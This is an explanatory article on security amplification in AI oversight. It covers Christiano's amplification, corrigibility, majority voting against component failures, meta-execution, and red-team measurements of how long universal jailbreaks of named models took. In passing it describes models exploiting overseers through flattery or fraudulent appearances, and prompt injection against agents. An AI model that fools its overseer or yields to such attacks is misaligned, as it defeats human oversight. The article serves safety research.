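# Security amplification: making an AI system built from many components harder to attack than any one of them

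## Building a stronger system from many calls to a weaker one

Security amplification is the problem of combining many AI components into a system that is harder to attack than any one of them. A component here is a single call to a language model, or to a person, that handles one piece of a larger task. Every component misbehaves on some inputs, such as a clever argument, a threat, or an odd string of characters. If somebody finds such an input and gets it to one component, the whole system may give a wrong answer. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem in 2016 as part of a larger plan for training AI systems to do work that no person can check unaided. The plan involves building systems out of many weak calls, where even a rare bad input matters a great deal.

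### Splitting a question

Most ways of training a model need a training signal, some measure of how good an output is. A program can supply it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it by demonstrating a task or rating the model's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither can supply an adequate signal, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's judgment of the designs may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how such systems turn out would provide new data only after ten years.

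Amplification handles the choice between two designs by delegating parts of it. Suppose a planner has a model that answers modest questions tolerably but the big question badly. She puts three questions to three separate copies: which design would serve passengers better, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each? The first copy answers that design A reaches more commuters, and the second that A costs a fifth more. The third answers that design B needs a tunnel through bad ground, which could cancel the saving. The planner picks A. She chose the questions and weighed the answers, which took value judgments such as how much money a better service is worth. She did not have to estimate passenger flows or tunnelling costs, and no copy had to answer the original question. If one of the three questions is still too big for a single copy, it can be split again. Cost, for example,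 can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction into what comparable projects cost and how this one differs.

The planner and her copies of the model together make up the amplified system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the model. It is slower than X and, if all goes well, somewhat better. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are already worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that a human team could not carry out in parallel.

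The scheme assumes that a person can name the smaller parts of a task and can do very small tasks directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) sets out both assumptions with an example from network security. A person can divide the defense of a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can judge directly whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The interactions are easy to forget, and a person who forgot them would get sound answers about the servers and the routers but miss attacks that involve both.

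### Distillation, repetition and HCH

A group of calls takes more compute than one call, and the total multiplies if every helper has helpers of its own. With three subquestions to each question, a tree that goes ten levels down contains 88,573 calls. To avoid this, developers use distillation. They collect questions together with the amplified system's answers, and train X to give those answers in one step. The planner then uses the improved X as her helper, which improves the group's answers again, and developers train X on the new answers. She still makes only three calls per question, but each call now benefits from the earlier rounds of training.

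In the 2018 version, X begins by answering at random, so the person ignores it and answers only easy questions, alone. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with progressively harder ones, with X always slightly less capable than the group it imitates. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, so a real person has to supply only a sample of decompositions. The finished model takes in the whole question at once instead of splitting it into a tree of subquestions, and it may reach its answers by a quite different route. It therefore keeps any protection that splitting gave during training only if it has learned that protection.

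Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program decomposing the problems in place of a person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split real tasks. The experiments also included no attacks.

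The overseer is whoever supplies the judgment that X trains on. At first this is the person alone, and later it is the person with the current model's help. If the repetition continued forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his illustration, a man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine to consult. Each of Hugh's answers can therefore draw on a tree of other Hughs, each of whom can pass questions on to more.

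Nobody can build HCH, but it helps separate the question of whether a tree of sensible people would reach good answers from the question of whether a trained model comes close to the tree. Christiano was hopeful about the first question but did not claim to have settled it. He also thought that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

### Why corrigibility might survive the rounds

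A scheme that trains each system on the judgment of the previous one could pass on that system's errors, or enlarge them. Christiano therefore aims for corrigibility, a looser goal than an exact copy of human values. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. In a text conversation, according to Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, this amounts to being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions.

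Christiano argues that an agent that simply pursues a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences will tend to build successors with the same distortion, so the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent with the same distortion still has enough information to predict that the overseer would want it corrected. Its errors therefore tend to shrink, and many imperfect starting points lead towards the same acceptable outcome. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Each round of amplification produces a new compound system whose aims may drift, but as long as the system remains corrigible, it keeps helping people to notice and manage the drift.

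He also thinks corrigible behaviour is fairly easy to learn. A model can predict that people object to being lied to, or that someone who presses the off switch wants the machine off, without a deep theory of human values. He argues that it is easier to tell whether a plan would mislead somebody than to invent the plan.

The weakest step, to my reader's eye or anyone's, is the one from the members to the group.

 

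Christiano himself gives an example in which one component is asked "What does the user want?" and returns a description of the user's values. A second component is given that description and asked what behaviour would best serve those values. Both steps look harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed description of someone's values and has no reason to accept correction. He concludes that it isn't enough for each component to act sensibly, and that whoever splits up the task must understand which kinds of optimisation to avoid.

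Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted the scheme as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he objects that Christiano's replies to individual objections seem to make other problems worse, and that he sees no single consistent set of choices under which everything works. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky also worries that a corrigibility principle that looks safe in a system below human level could lead to extreme behaviour when a more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it might later reconsider. Neither man offers a proof, and the toy experiments do not help settle the dispute.

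Christiano concedes that a model can learn corrigible reasoning from examples and still fail on inputs unlike them, so *Corrigibility* does not treat learned corrigibility as adequate protection against robustness failures.

### Inherited weaknesses

A bad input is one on which a component misbehaves with unacceptably high probability. An attack is a bad input, or a sequence of messages, that a person or search process has found. Adding copies of a component does not help by itself. If an argument persuades one copy of a person to misbehave, it will persuade ten copies as well, and a vote among them cannot correct the error.

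People have such weaknesses, and training passes them on to models. If an overseer gives in to a certain kind of threat, a model that imitates the overseer accurately will give in too. A model trained to get the overseer's approval picks up the weakness in a different way. Its outputs are inputs to the overseer, so any output that frightens, flatters or confuses the overseer into giving a high rating earns the same reward as a good one.

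Search makes this much worse. Suppose that one candidate output in a million exploits a flaw in the overseer and gets a higher rating than any honest answer. A system that draws a thousand candidates and keeps the best-rated one will select such an output about once in a thousand runs. With ten million candidates, it will do so almost every time. This can happen without any part of the system intending harm, because selecting the highest-rated output is enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction learns to keep up fraudulent appearances.

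Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes some familiar flaws of this kind. Reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, have scored long answers above better ones and rewarded answers that flatter the rater's beliefs. The plan adds that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. That would be a problem for amplification, which works by reducing hard questions to simple ones.

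The method of distillation affects the risk that a system in training will exploit the helper model used to align it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, subjectively rates this risk as high for training on human feedback, medium for amplification with imitation, and low to medium for plain imitation. The order makes sense because a model that only copies its teacher has no score to gain by fooling it, though it still copies the teacher's weaknesses.

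In a decomposed system, one corrupted answer can corrupt the final answer, and distillation can then train the next model on it. Christiano hoped that each round would instead produce a group somewhat harder to attack than its members. The next model would learn from that group, and the weaknesses inherited from the person would shrink over successive rounds. Weaknesses introduced by the learning process itself would remain and need a separate remedy.

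### Decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Decomposition is now one of several proposed methods for supervising strong models that Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight. Their goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited time to reflect. They group iterated amplification with debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. As of October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

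Some later tests of splitting partly reverse the roles, with the model splitting the question and people filling the gaps. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divides each question, answers the parts, and flags for a person every part where its stated confidence is below 0.8. This beat both unassisted people and the AI alone on one dataset. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the researchers attribute the benefit there to the structure of the decomposition.

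*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) tested a similar procedure on 3,957 safety-related questions, with three people answering each. Accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with it. On the questions that Google's Gemini model had got wrong, however, human accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the drop. On one dataset, the model had also already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Even so, the result is a concern for systems that rely on people to catch the model's mistakes.

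Splitting a question into parts can itself be a means of attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even knowing that one exists. In amplification the person chooses the subquestions, which should make this trick harder. That protection weakens if the person lets the model choose them too, and Christiano and colleagues expected this to happen with sophisticated models.

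Decomposition has become a common way to build agent systems, in which language models carry out long tasks with software tools. One call plans the work, others search, read files or write code, and another assembles the results. Engineers do this mainly to save time and keep each call's material manageable, and seldom to limit what an attacker can put in front of a component. A call that reads a web page may obey instructions planted there, an attack known as prompt injection. There is also no settled way to supervise such systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, layered reward models and the checking of individual reasoning steps, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for agents in production. Step-by-step checking works best in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, but open-ended agent work often has no such answers.

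## Failures by chance and failures on chosen inputs

A system of many components can fail because one of them happens to go wrong, or because somebody has found an input that makes it go wrong almost every time. In October 2016, Christiano distinguished reliability amplification, which aims to prevent chance failures, from security amplification, which deals with attacks. Running a component several times and comparing the answers is a good defence against chance failures, but it can make failure slightly more likely when an attacker has chosen the input well.

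### Lowering the chance of an accident

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, unrelated to anything he has read or been asked. Several copies of him working together and checking one another might act on such an urge only one day in a billion, because two of them are very unlikely to have it at once.

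The formal definition models running an agent as drawing a policy at random from a distribution A. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent responds to whatever it observes, and it counts as benign only if it behaves acceptably on every input. The agent is ε-close to benign if some distribution over benign policies is within total variation distance ε of A, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. Roughly, A supplies a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε. Reliability amplification is the task of building a system A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A and any other available tools, and A⁺ may take a day to do what A does in a second.

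Amplification needs some such repair because every extra call adds another chance of failure. If each of ten calls fails with probability 1%, and one failure spoils the answer, the group fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The ten-level tree of 88,573 calls fails about 8.5% of the time even if each call fails only once in a million. Distillation then carries the higher failure rate into the next model, and the next round of splitting multiplies it again. At ten calls a round, a component that initially fails once in a hundred million calls would fail more than half the time after eight rounds.

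Christiano's remedy is a vote. The system draws three agents from A, lets them talk for a while, and has each propose an action. Each agent then marks each proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

With ε at 1%, the chance that two or three of the agents are bad is only about 0.03%, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. Exactly one agent is bad about 2.9% of the time, so the overall failure rate depends mostly on how often that agent wins the vote. If the good agents could not tell good proposals from bad ones, it would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be back at 1%. If they can limit it to one win in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%. If it never wins, only the 0.03% remains, which is about 3ε², so a perfect vote reduces a failure rate of ε to one of order ε². Christiano treats this as the best case and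 thinks it more likely that a vote will divide the failure rate by some constant, which he hopes is large.

### What the vote requires

Engineers have long protected computers in a similar way, by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This works because a calculation has one correct result, and every machine that has not failed will produce it. But a request such as "draft a reply to this letter" has many good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of this agent with different good answers cannot agree on one, a vote cannot distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, so it cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies therefore need a way to reach a consensus.

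Consensus is harder when a task takes many steps. Three engineers might each have a sound design for a bridge, with a first step that makes sense only as part of that design. Once the group votes for one engineer's first step, only that engineer knows what should come next, and the other two cannot take over if that engineer fails. Christiano concludes that the agents must be able to turn any agent's private plan or memory into a shared version that the others can continue from. It would also be enough for any two of them to share it, if the third could judge between them when they later disagreed.

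The agents also need roughly equal abilities. With three draws, the chance of at least one bad agent is about 3ε. A bad agent that cannot get its own proposal adopted can still influence the choice between the other two. If it is no cleverer than the other agents, they can offset this by choosing the better of the two proposals. A much cleverer one can push them towards whichever proposal has a flaw too subtle for them to see. The probability of such failures is proportional to ε, so the vote no longer reduces the failure rate to ε². For example, two well-meaning people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably not control the outcome, even though they outnumber it.

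A reliability step also tends to make the system less capable, because an agent that spends part of its time arguing over and judging proposals has less time for the task. A capability step, which splits a task among more calls, tends to make the system more capable but less reliable. The plan works only if some mixture of the two steps makes the system both more capable and more reliable.

Suppose that a capability step adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a reliability step divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ of capability. After n capability steps and m reliability steps, capability has risen if nΔ′ > mΔ, and the failure rate has fallen if m log R > n log R′. Some choice of n and m satisfies both conditions exactly when

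Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

A capability step must add more capability for each unit of reliability it loses than a vote gives up to restore that unit. Suppose a capability step adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a vote lowers capability by 2 units and makes failures a hundred times rarer. One step of each adds 1 unit of capability and cuts the failure rate tenfold. If a vote only halved the failure rate, offsetting one capability step would take more than three votes, which would lose over 6 units of capability when the step had added only 3.

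The condition is much easier to meet if the vote achieves its best case, turning any failure rate ε into 3ε². A capability step that multiplies the failure rate by ten, followed by such a vote, takes ε to 300ε², which is an improvement whenever ε is below 1 in 300. The more reliable the components are, the more capability steps the system can take between votes. With a starting rate below 1 in 30,000, it can take two before each vote and still reduce the failure rate. The failure rate still has a floor, which depends on how reliable the original person and the learning procedure are. Christiano thought the general condition plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

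Training by reward gives some protection against random mistakes by the overseer. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a wrong one at random 1% of the time, an action's average reward shifts by at most 0.01, and a well-trained model will still avoid actions that are much worse than the alternatives. Averaging does not help if the overseer misjudges a particular output every time, because then the average reward for that output is also wrong.

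### The same vote on a bad input

A simplified vote makes the difference between accidents and attacks easy to calculate. Three copies of a component each answer yes or no, and the majority wins. Each copy independently gets a given input wrong with probability p. The group fails if at least two copies fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

| One copy fails on this input | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 11 fails |
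|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.9997 |

On an ordinary input, where each copy fails once in a hundred tries, a majority vote of three copies cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. On an input that an attacker chose because it fools each copy nine times in ten, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time, and adding more copies pushes that figure closer to 100%. Adding copies helps only when each copy fails less than half the time. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces the rigorous study of majority voting to Condorcet in 1785. That work usually assumes each expert has a fixed probability of being right, whereas an attacker looks for an input on which that probability collapses.

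An average failure rate can hide the difference between failures by chance and failures on particular inputs. Suppose that one component fails at random on 1% of its attempts at any question, and another always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. Taking a majority vote over three attempts reduces the first component's rate to 0.03% but leaves the second's at 1%. An attacker who can choose the questions, and who finds one that defeats the second component, can make it fail every time. Testers need to ask the same questions repeatedly to tell the two components apart.

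Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and later first author on Google DeepMind's plan, asked Christiano where a failure that does not depend on the input would come from. If some questions are very likely to make an agent fail, the vote makes failure even more likely on them. Shah took the vote to be aimed at a fault in the agent's motives that could appear on any question. But he expected an agent to become uncooperative in response to something it had read. If the components were meant to see inputs so small that they always cooperate, he could not see why there would be any probability of failure left to reduce.

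The definition allows for such failures because it treats the system's policy as drawn at random. A person, for example, can have a bad day. For a language model, the two obvious sources of chance are the random sampling of words as it writes and the accidents of a training run. A vote among copies of one trained model can reduce failures from sampling but not from training, because the copies share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If training had a 1% chance of producing a model with bad motives, three copies of the result will almost always be all good or all bad, so the chance stays at 1%. Reducing it would take models from separate training runs that also fail independently of one another.

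### A million votes and the errors copies share

The longest test of voting in a decomposed task contained both kinds of error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini received a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position.

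An error rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. The researchers therefore kept asking for answers at each step until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3 votes, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and the whole puzzle comes out right with probability 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error using this lead. A lead of four votes would give the same probability of success on a task of a billion steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of the calls rises only a little faster than the length of the task.

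The formula also shows when this method fails. If a call is right only one time in ten on some step, and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes confirms the wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues say that a correct answer must be likely and that no wrong answer may be more likely. The puzzle also suited voting because the strategy fixed the right move at each step, so good answers matched exactly and there was no need to judge whether they agreed. For open-ended work, the researchers suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this would add another component that can fail.

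Before the full run, two trial runs were made on the same sample of 10,000 steps. No step went wrong in both, and the errors looked independent. In the full run, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. The trial covered about 1% of the task, so it could easily have missed these steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. In practice, this happened much more often when the software accepted long answers and tidied up badly formatted ones.

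Discarding suspicious answers helped most. Once an answer ran past about 700 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten. The researchers discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where two votes failed together. They also suggest rewording the question between votes, so that the same phrase does not cause every copy to fail.

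The result is strong evidence that voting can control accidental errors over a very long task. It also partly answers Shah's question, since most of the errors appeared on some attempts but not others. But nobody was attacking the system. The puzzle determined which positions the model saw, and only a handful in a million were difficult. An attacker who could choose the positions would pick the difficult ones.

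Shared errors can make a majority vote fail more often even without an attacker. Suppose three copies each fail with probability p. With probability ρ they all do the same thing, right or wrong, and otherwise they act independently. A majority then fails with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)(3p² − 2p³). If p is 1% and ρ is 10%, the majority fails about 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.03% if the copies were always independent. Adding copies cannot bring the rate below ρp, which is 0.1% here.

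The same difficulty affects decisions about whether an AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the safety research, and imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten billion cases. If all ten rested on the same doubtful assumption, they could all be wrong one time in ten.

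AI agents that share weights, training data and reward models are likely to share mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' work to be more correlated than people's work. Checking their papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Existing methods of splitting up a judgment, including iterated amplification, offer no good way to recombine these correlated probabilities. The researchers base this on argument rather than experiment, and they propose testing how well agents predict sets of related events.

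Training on human approval can make accidental failures more like attacks. It tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at catching. The errors a reviewer faces are then no longer a random sample, and a second reviewer with the same blind spots will miss them too.

### Security as the difficulty of finding an attack

Security amplification aims to turn an agent with policy A into a significantly more secure system, A⁺, built from copies of A. Christiano measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly. Behaving badly means, roughly, failing to do even approximately what people want. Elsewhere he describes the goal as a system that behaves acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. In the definition of reliability,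 the good policy behaves well on every input, and whether the system draws that policy is a matter of chance. Under the definition of security, the system may always fail on some inputs, as long as nobody can find them.

The rarity of bad inputs is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that a component fails only when it reads one particular string of twelve letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so random testing will almost certainly never find the bad one. If the component gives no hint until the whole string is right, an attacker can only guess. But if its answers become slightly stranger with each correct letter, the attacker can work out the string one letter at a time, in at most 312 tries, even though the bad input is just as rare. A model in training often has a similar advantage, because an overseer's ratings show which outputs are getting closer to a high score.

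Having many bad inputs does not necessarily make a component easy to attack either. Secure hash functions turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Infinitely many pairs of different files share a fingerprint, but finding one such pair is impractical. A component that failed only on such pairs would have infinitely many bad inputs, but an attacker would be very unlikely to find one.

How hard it is to find an input that causes a failure depends on who is searching. If someone plants a secret password that makes a model misbehave, they can use it easily, but an outsider would find it nearly impossible to guess. Christiano said he would be satisfied with security against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Wei Dai did not see how that made the problem easier. A mathematical proof of security would need a precise definition of "no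 smarter than", which seemed very hard to write. The other approach he knew was to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them, which fails against anyone even slightly cleverer than the defenders.

Difficulty can be measured in more than one way, and Christiano asks only that A⁺ be substantially harder to attack by some reasonable measure. Each round must multiply the difficulty rather than add a fixed amount, because he wants very high security after a realistic number of rounds. If an attack initially takes an hour to find, then after twenty rounds it takes 21 hours if each round adds an hour, but about 120 years if each round doubles the time.

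Security amplification needs a starting agent that is already fairly secure. If random inputs often make the agent fail, Christiano thinks the method is probably hopeless, much as a vote is hopeless when most voters are wrong. He considers people secure enough to start from. The group of agents must also become safer without first discovering its own weakness. It would be good if the group became clever enough to find its flaw and guard against it, but the method has to protect agents of modest ability against attackers smarter than they are.

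The definition leaves out two problems besides the flaws that the learning process adds. First, a model may be unable to represent a fully secure policy, however good the system it imitates. Second, security amplification cannot protect an overseer from the agent that the overseer is training. Distillation relies on the overseer to judge that agent's outputs correctly, so an overseer who can be fooled at that stage needs some other protection first.

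Christiano expects security and capability to come from the same mechanism, and reliability from a different one. In the broad sense, a more capable system handles more inputs well, including hostile ones. He still treats security and capability as separate problems, partly because a weaker claim is easier to test. Methods for security and reliability can work together. If randomising what the components see cuts an attack's success rate on a single component from 90% to 5%, a majority vote among three independent copies can then cut it to about 0.7%. Security amplification therefore only has to stop the attacks that succeed often, and voting can deal with the rest.

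### Measuring the difficulty in hours and dollars

Testers now measure something close to Christiano's quantity. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time expert attackers needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours and a new kind of attack for another model released six months later.

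That is about a 40-fold increase. It came after several companies added layers of protection, including new safety training, separate models that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. This gives some support to the general idea that a combination can be much harder to attack than a single model. It is weaker evidence for security amplification itself, because the two models differed in many ways and the protection came from adding different kinds of safeguard rather than combining copies of the same model.

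The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbreaks worked reliably, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Inputs like these belong in the bottom row of the table, where asking more copies of the same model makes failure more likely.

The effort needed to break a model also varies widely between systems and topics. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), reports that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. A model that takes hours to break on biology may take only minutes on other subjects, because companies have focused their defenses on a few kinds of misuse. An attacker who only needs one component of a larger system to misbehave in some way can pick the least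 protected subject.

More capable models are not reliably more secure. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A more capable model can be easier to break if it understands a code or language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Christiano's broad notion of capability includes coping with hostile inputs, so these findings do not refute it. But developers cannot assume that a group that has become better at answering questions has also become harder to attack.

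In 2026 the institute's red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks that the model carried out as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The six hours and the earlier seven are not directly comparable, since one test concerned hacking and the other biology.

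Such times are upper limits on the true difficulty, because a different team might find a quicker attack. They also depend on tools. The same red team has used a program that sends a model thousands of automated questions until an attack succeeds, and an expert can make far more attempts in an hour with such a program than without one.

FAR AI has tried to measure the difficulty of an attack in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. As of July 2026, it had found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It estimated that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

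Using a known attack takes far less effort than finding one, so only the first attacker has to do all the work. The attack that broke a model in 10 minutes was that fast because somebody had already found and published the model's weakness.

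## Meta-execution: no component sees the whole input

Christiano's proposal for security amplification changes what each component reads, because a vote cannot protect a group of components that all read the same bad input. In meta-execution, the components receive a task as a collection of linked fragments, and each component opens only the few it needs. An attacker can still choose the input but can no longer show all of it to any one component.

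### Messages and pointers

The basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages. A component can pass on a pointer, or ask another component about it, without seeing the message it points to. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up reasoning, illustrates this with multiplication. One worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", with the numbers in brackets to hide them. The next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" She can open #2 and read the number, or leave both closed and ask a third worker whether #1 equals 1.

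Messages can contain pointers to other messages, so a large object can be represented as a tree of small ones. For example, a book can be a message that contains its first sentence and a pointer to another message, which contains the second sentence and another pointer, and so on. A component can then work on a book, or a list of a million items, that it doesn't have time to read.

Pointers alone hide the data, but a worker who multiplies #1 by #2 still reads the question she has to answer. Meta-execution hides the question too. When a task arrives for an agent, the system sends a component a question that amounts to "What should an agent in state [a] do after receiving input [b]?", where the state is whatever the agent remembers. The component sees that one line and can open a pointer, create a new agent that has read nothing yet, send an agent a message and read the answer, or send a reply,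 which ends its own work. After each step it sees the result and decides what should happen next. The reply to the first question determines what the whole system does and remembers.

Pointers can refer to agents as well as messages, and no step changes an existing agent or message. If a component asks an agent a question, it gets back an answer and a pointer to a new version of the agent that remembers the exchange, while the old version stays the same. Christiano chose this design because components that could rewrite shared messages would need to know who else relied on those messages, and for what. With fixed messages, a component only has to give an accurate and helpful answer to whoever asked. A useful side effect is that if a message corrupts one copy of an agent, the earlier copy stays intact. People cannot be copied, so Ought suggests giving the follow-up question to a different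 worker, along with the first worker's notes.

Christiano also proposed a budget to stop the tree from growing without limit. The first agent might start with a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that wants an answer must give part of its budget to the agent that supplies it. An agent with nothing left has to reply at once, even if only to explain that it ran out.

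### One sentence, read by nine components

Suppose a system sorts messages by whether they report that something is happening or that it is not. It receives the sentence "Maria is not playing solitaire." After an earlier stage has grouped the letters into words, the system might process the sentence as follows.

| Component | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What should an agent in state [a] do after receiving input [b]?" | Opens [a], finds the sorting instructions, and asks what [b] means |
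| 2 | "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words [c]?" | Gives each word to a separate component, without opening it, and asks what kind of word it is |
| 3 to 7 | One word each: "Maria", "is", "not", "playing", "solitaire" | Reply with a type, such as "a name" or "a negation" |
| 8 | "How do a name [d], a linking verb [e], a negation [f], a verb [g] and a noun [h] fit together?" | Replies "The assertion that [x] satisfies [y]" |
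| 9 | "Does the assertion that [x] satisfies [y] report that something is happening?" | Opens [y], reads "does not satisfy [z]", and replies "no" |

[z] points to another message, "is currently performing action [w]", and [w] leads to the parts "playing" and "solitaire". Anyone who needs to know more about the action can look at those parts, but this task doesn't require it.

No component reads more than one word of the sentence. Component 2 would read the same line whatever the sentence was, so the attacker can't influence its input. Components 8 and 9 read a description that other components wrote, and only its general shape depends on the sentence.

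The system has to output its answer as ordinary text, and Christiano breaks this step down too. The system asks what string to output, then what its first character is, then what that character's standard numeric code is. It can find the number by asking whether it is zero and whether it is odd or even, then halving it, rounding down, and repeating. The letter "n" has the code 110, which takes seven odd-or-even answers. If a component answers a yes-or-no question with something else, the system can ask again.

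This is a lot of work for something that one component could do at a glance, and a thousand-word message would need far more. Christiano proposes spreading the work over successive rounds of amplification and distillation. One round breaks a long message into sentences, which components read whole. Another makes reading sentences safer by breaking them into words, because components can handle smaller tasks more carefully.

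What most components read therefore depends on both the original input and how other components have processed it. The attacker controls only the input. The processing components try not to create anything that they or other components would handle badly, so an attacker has to overcome that effort as well. The exceptions are components such as 3 to 7, which read small pieces of the input directly.

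Christiano applied the idea to three hypothetical weaknesses. He did not think he could prove that meta-execution would deal with any of them, and aimed only to explain why it might.

### A phrase that causes failure on sight

Suppose a component fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". It would fail if it read the sentence about Maria in the ordinary way. In the process shown in the table, no component sees the phrase, and the system still gets the right answer.

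The system did this without identifying the phrase as dangerous. A defence that had to find the phrase first would not count as security amplification. The search would also be risky because, by assumption, any component that encounters the phrase fails.

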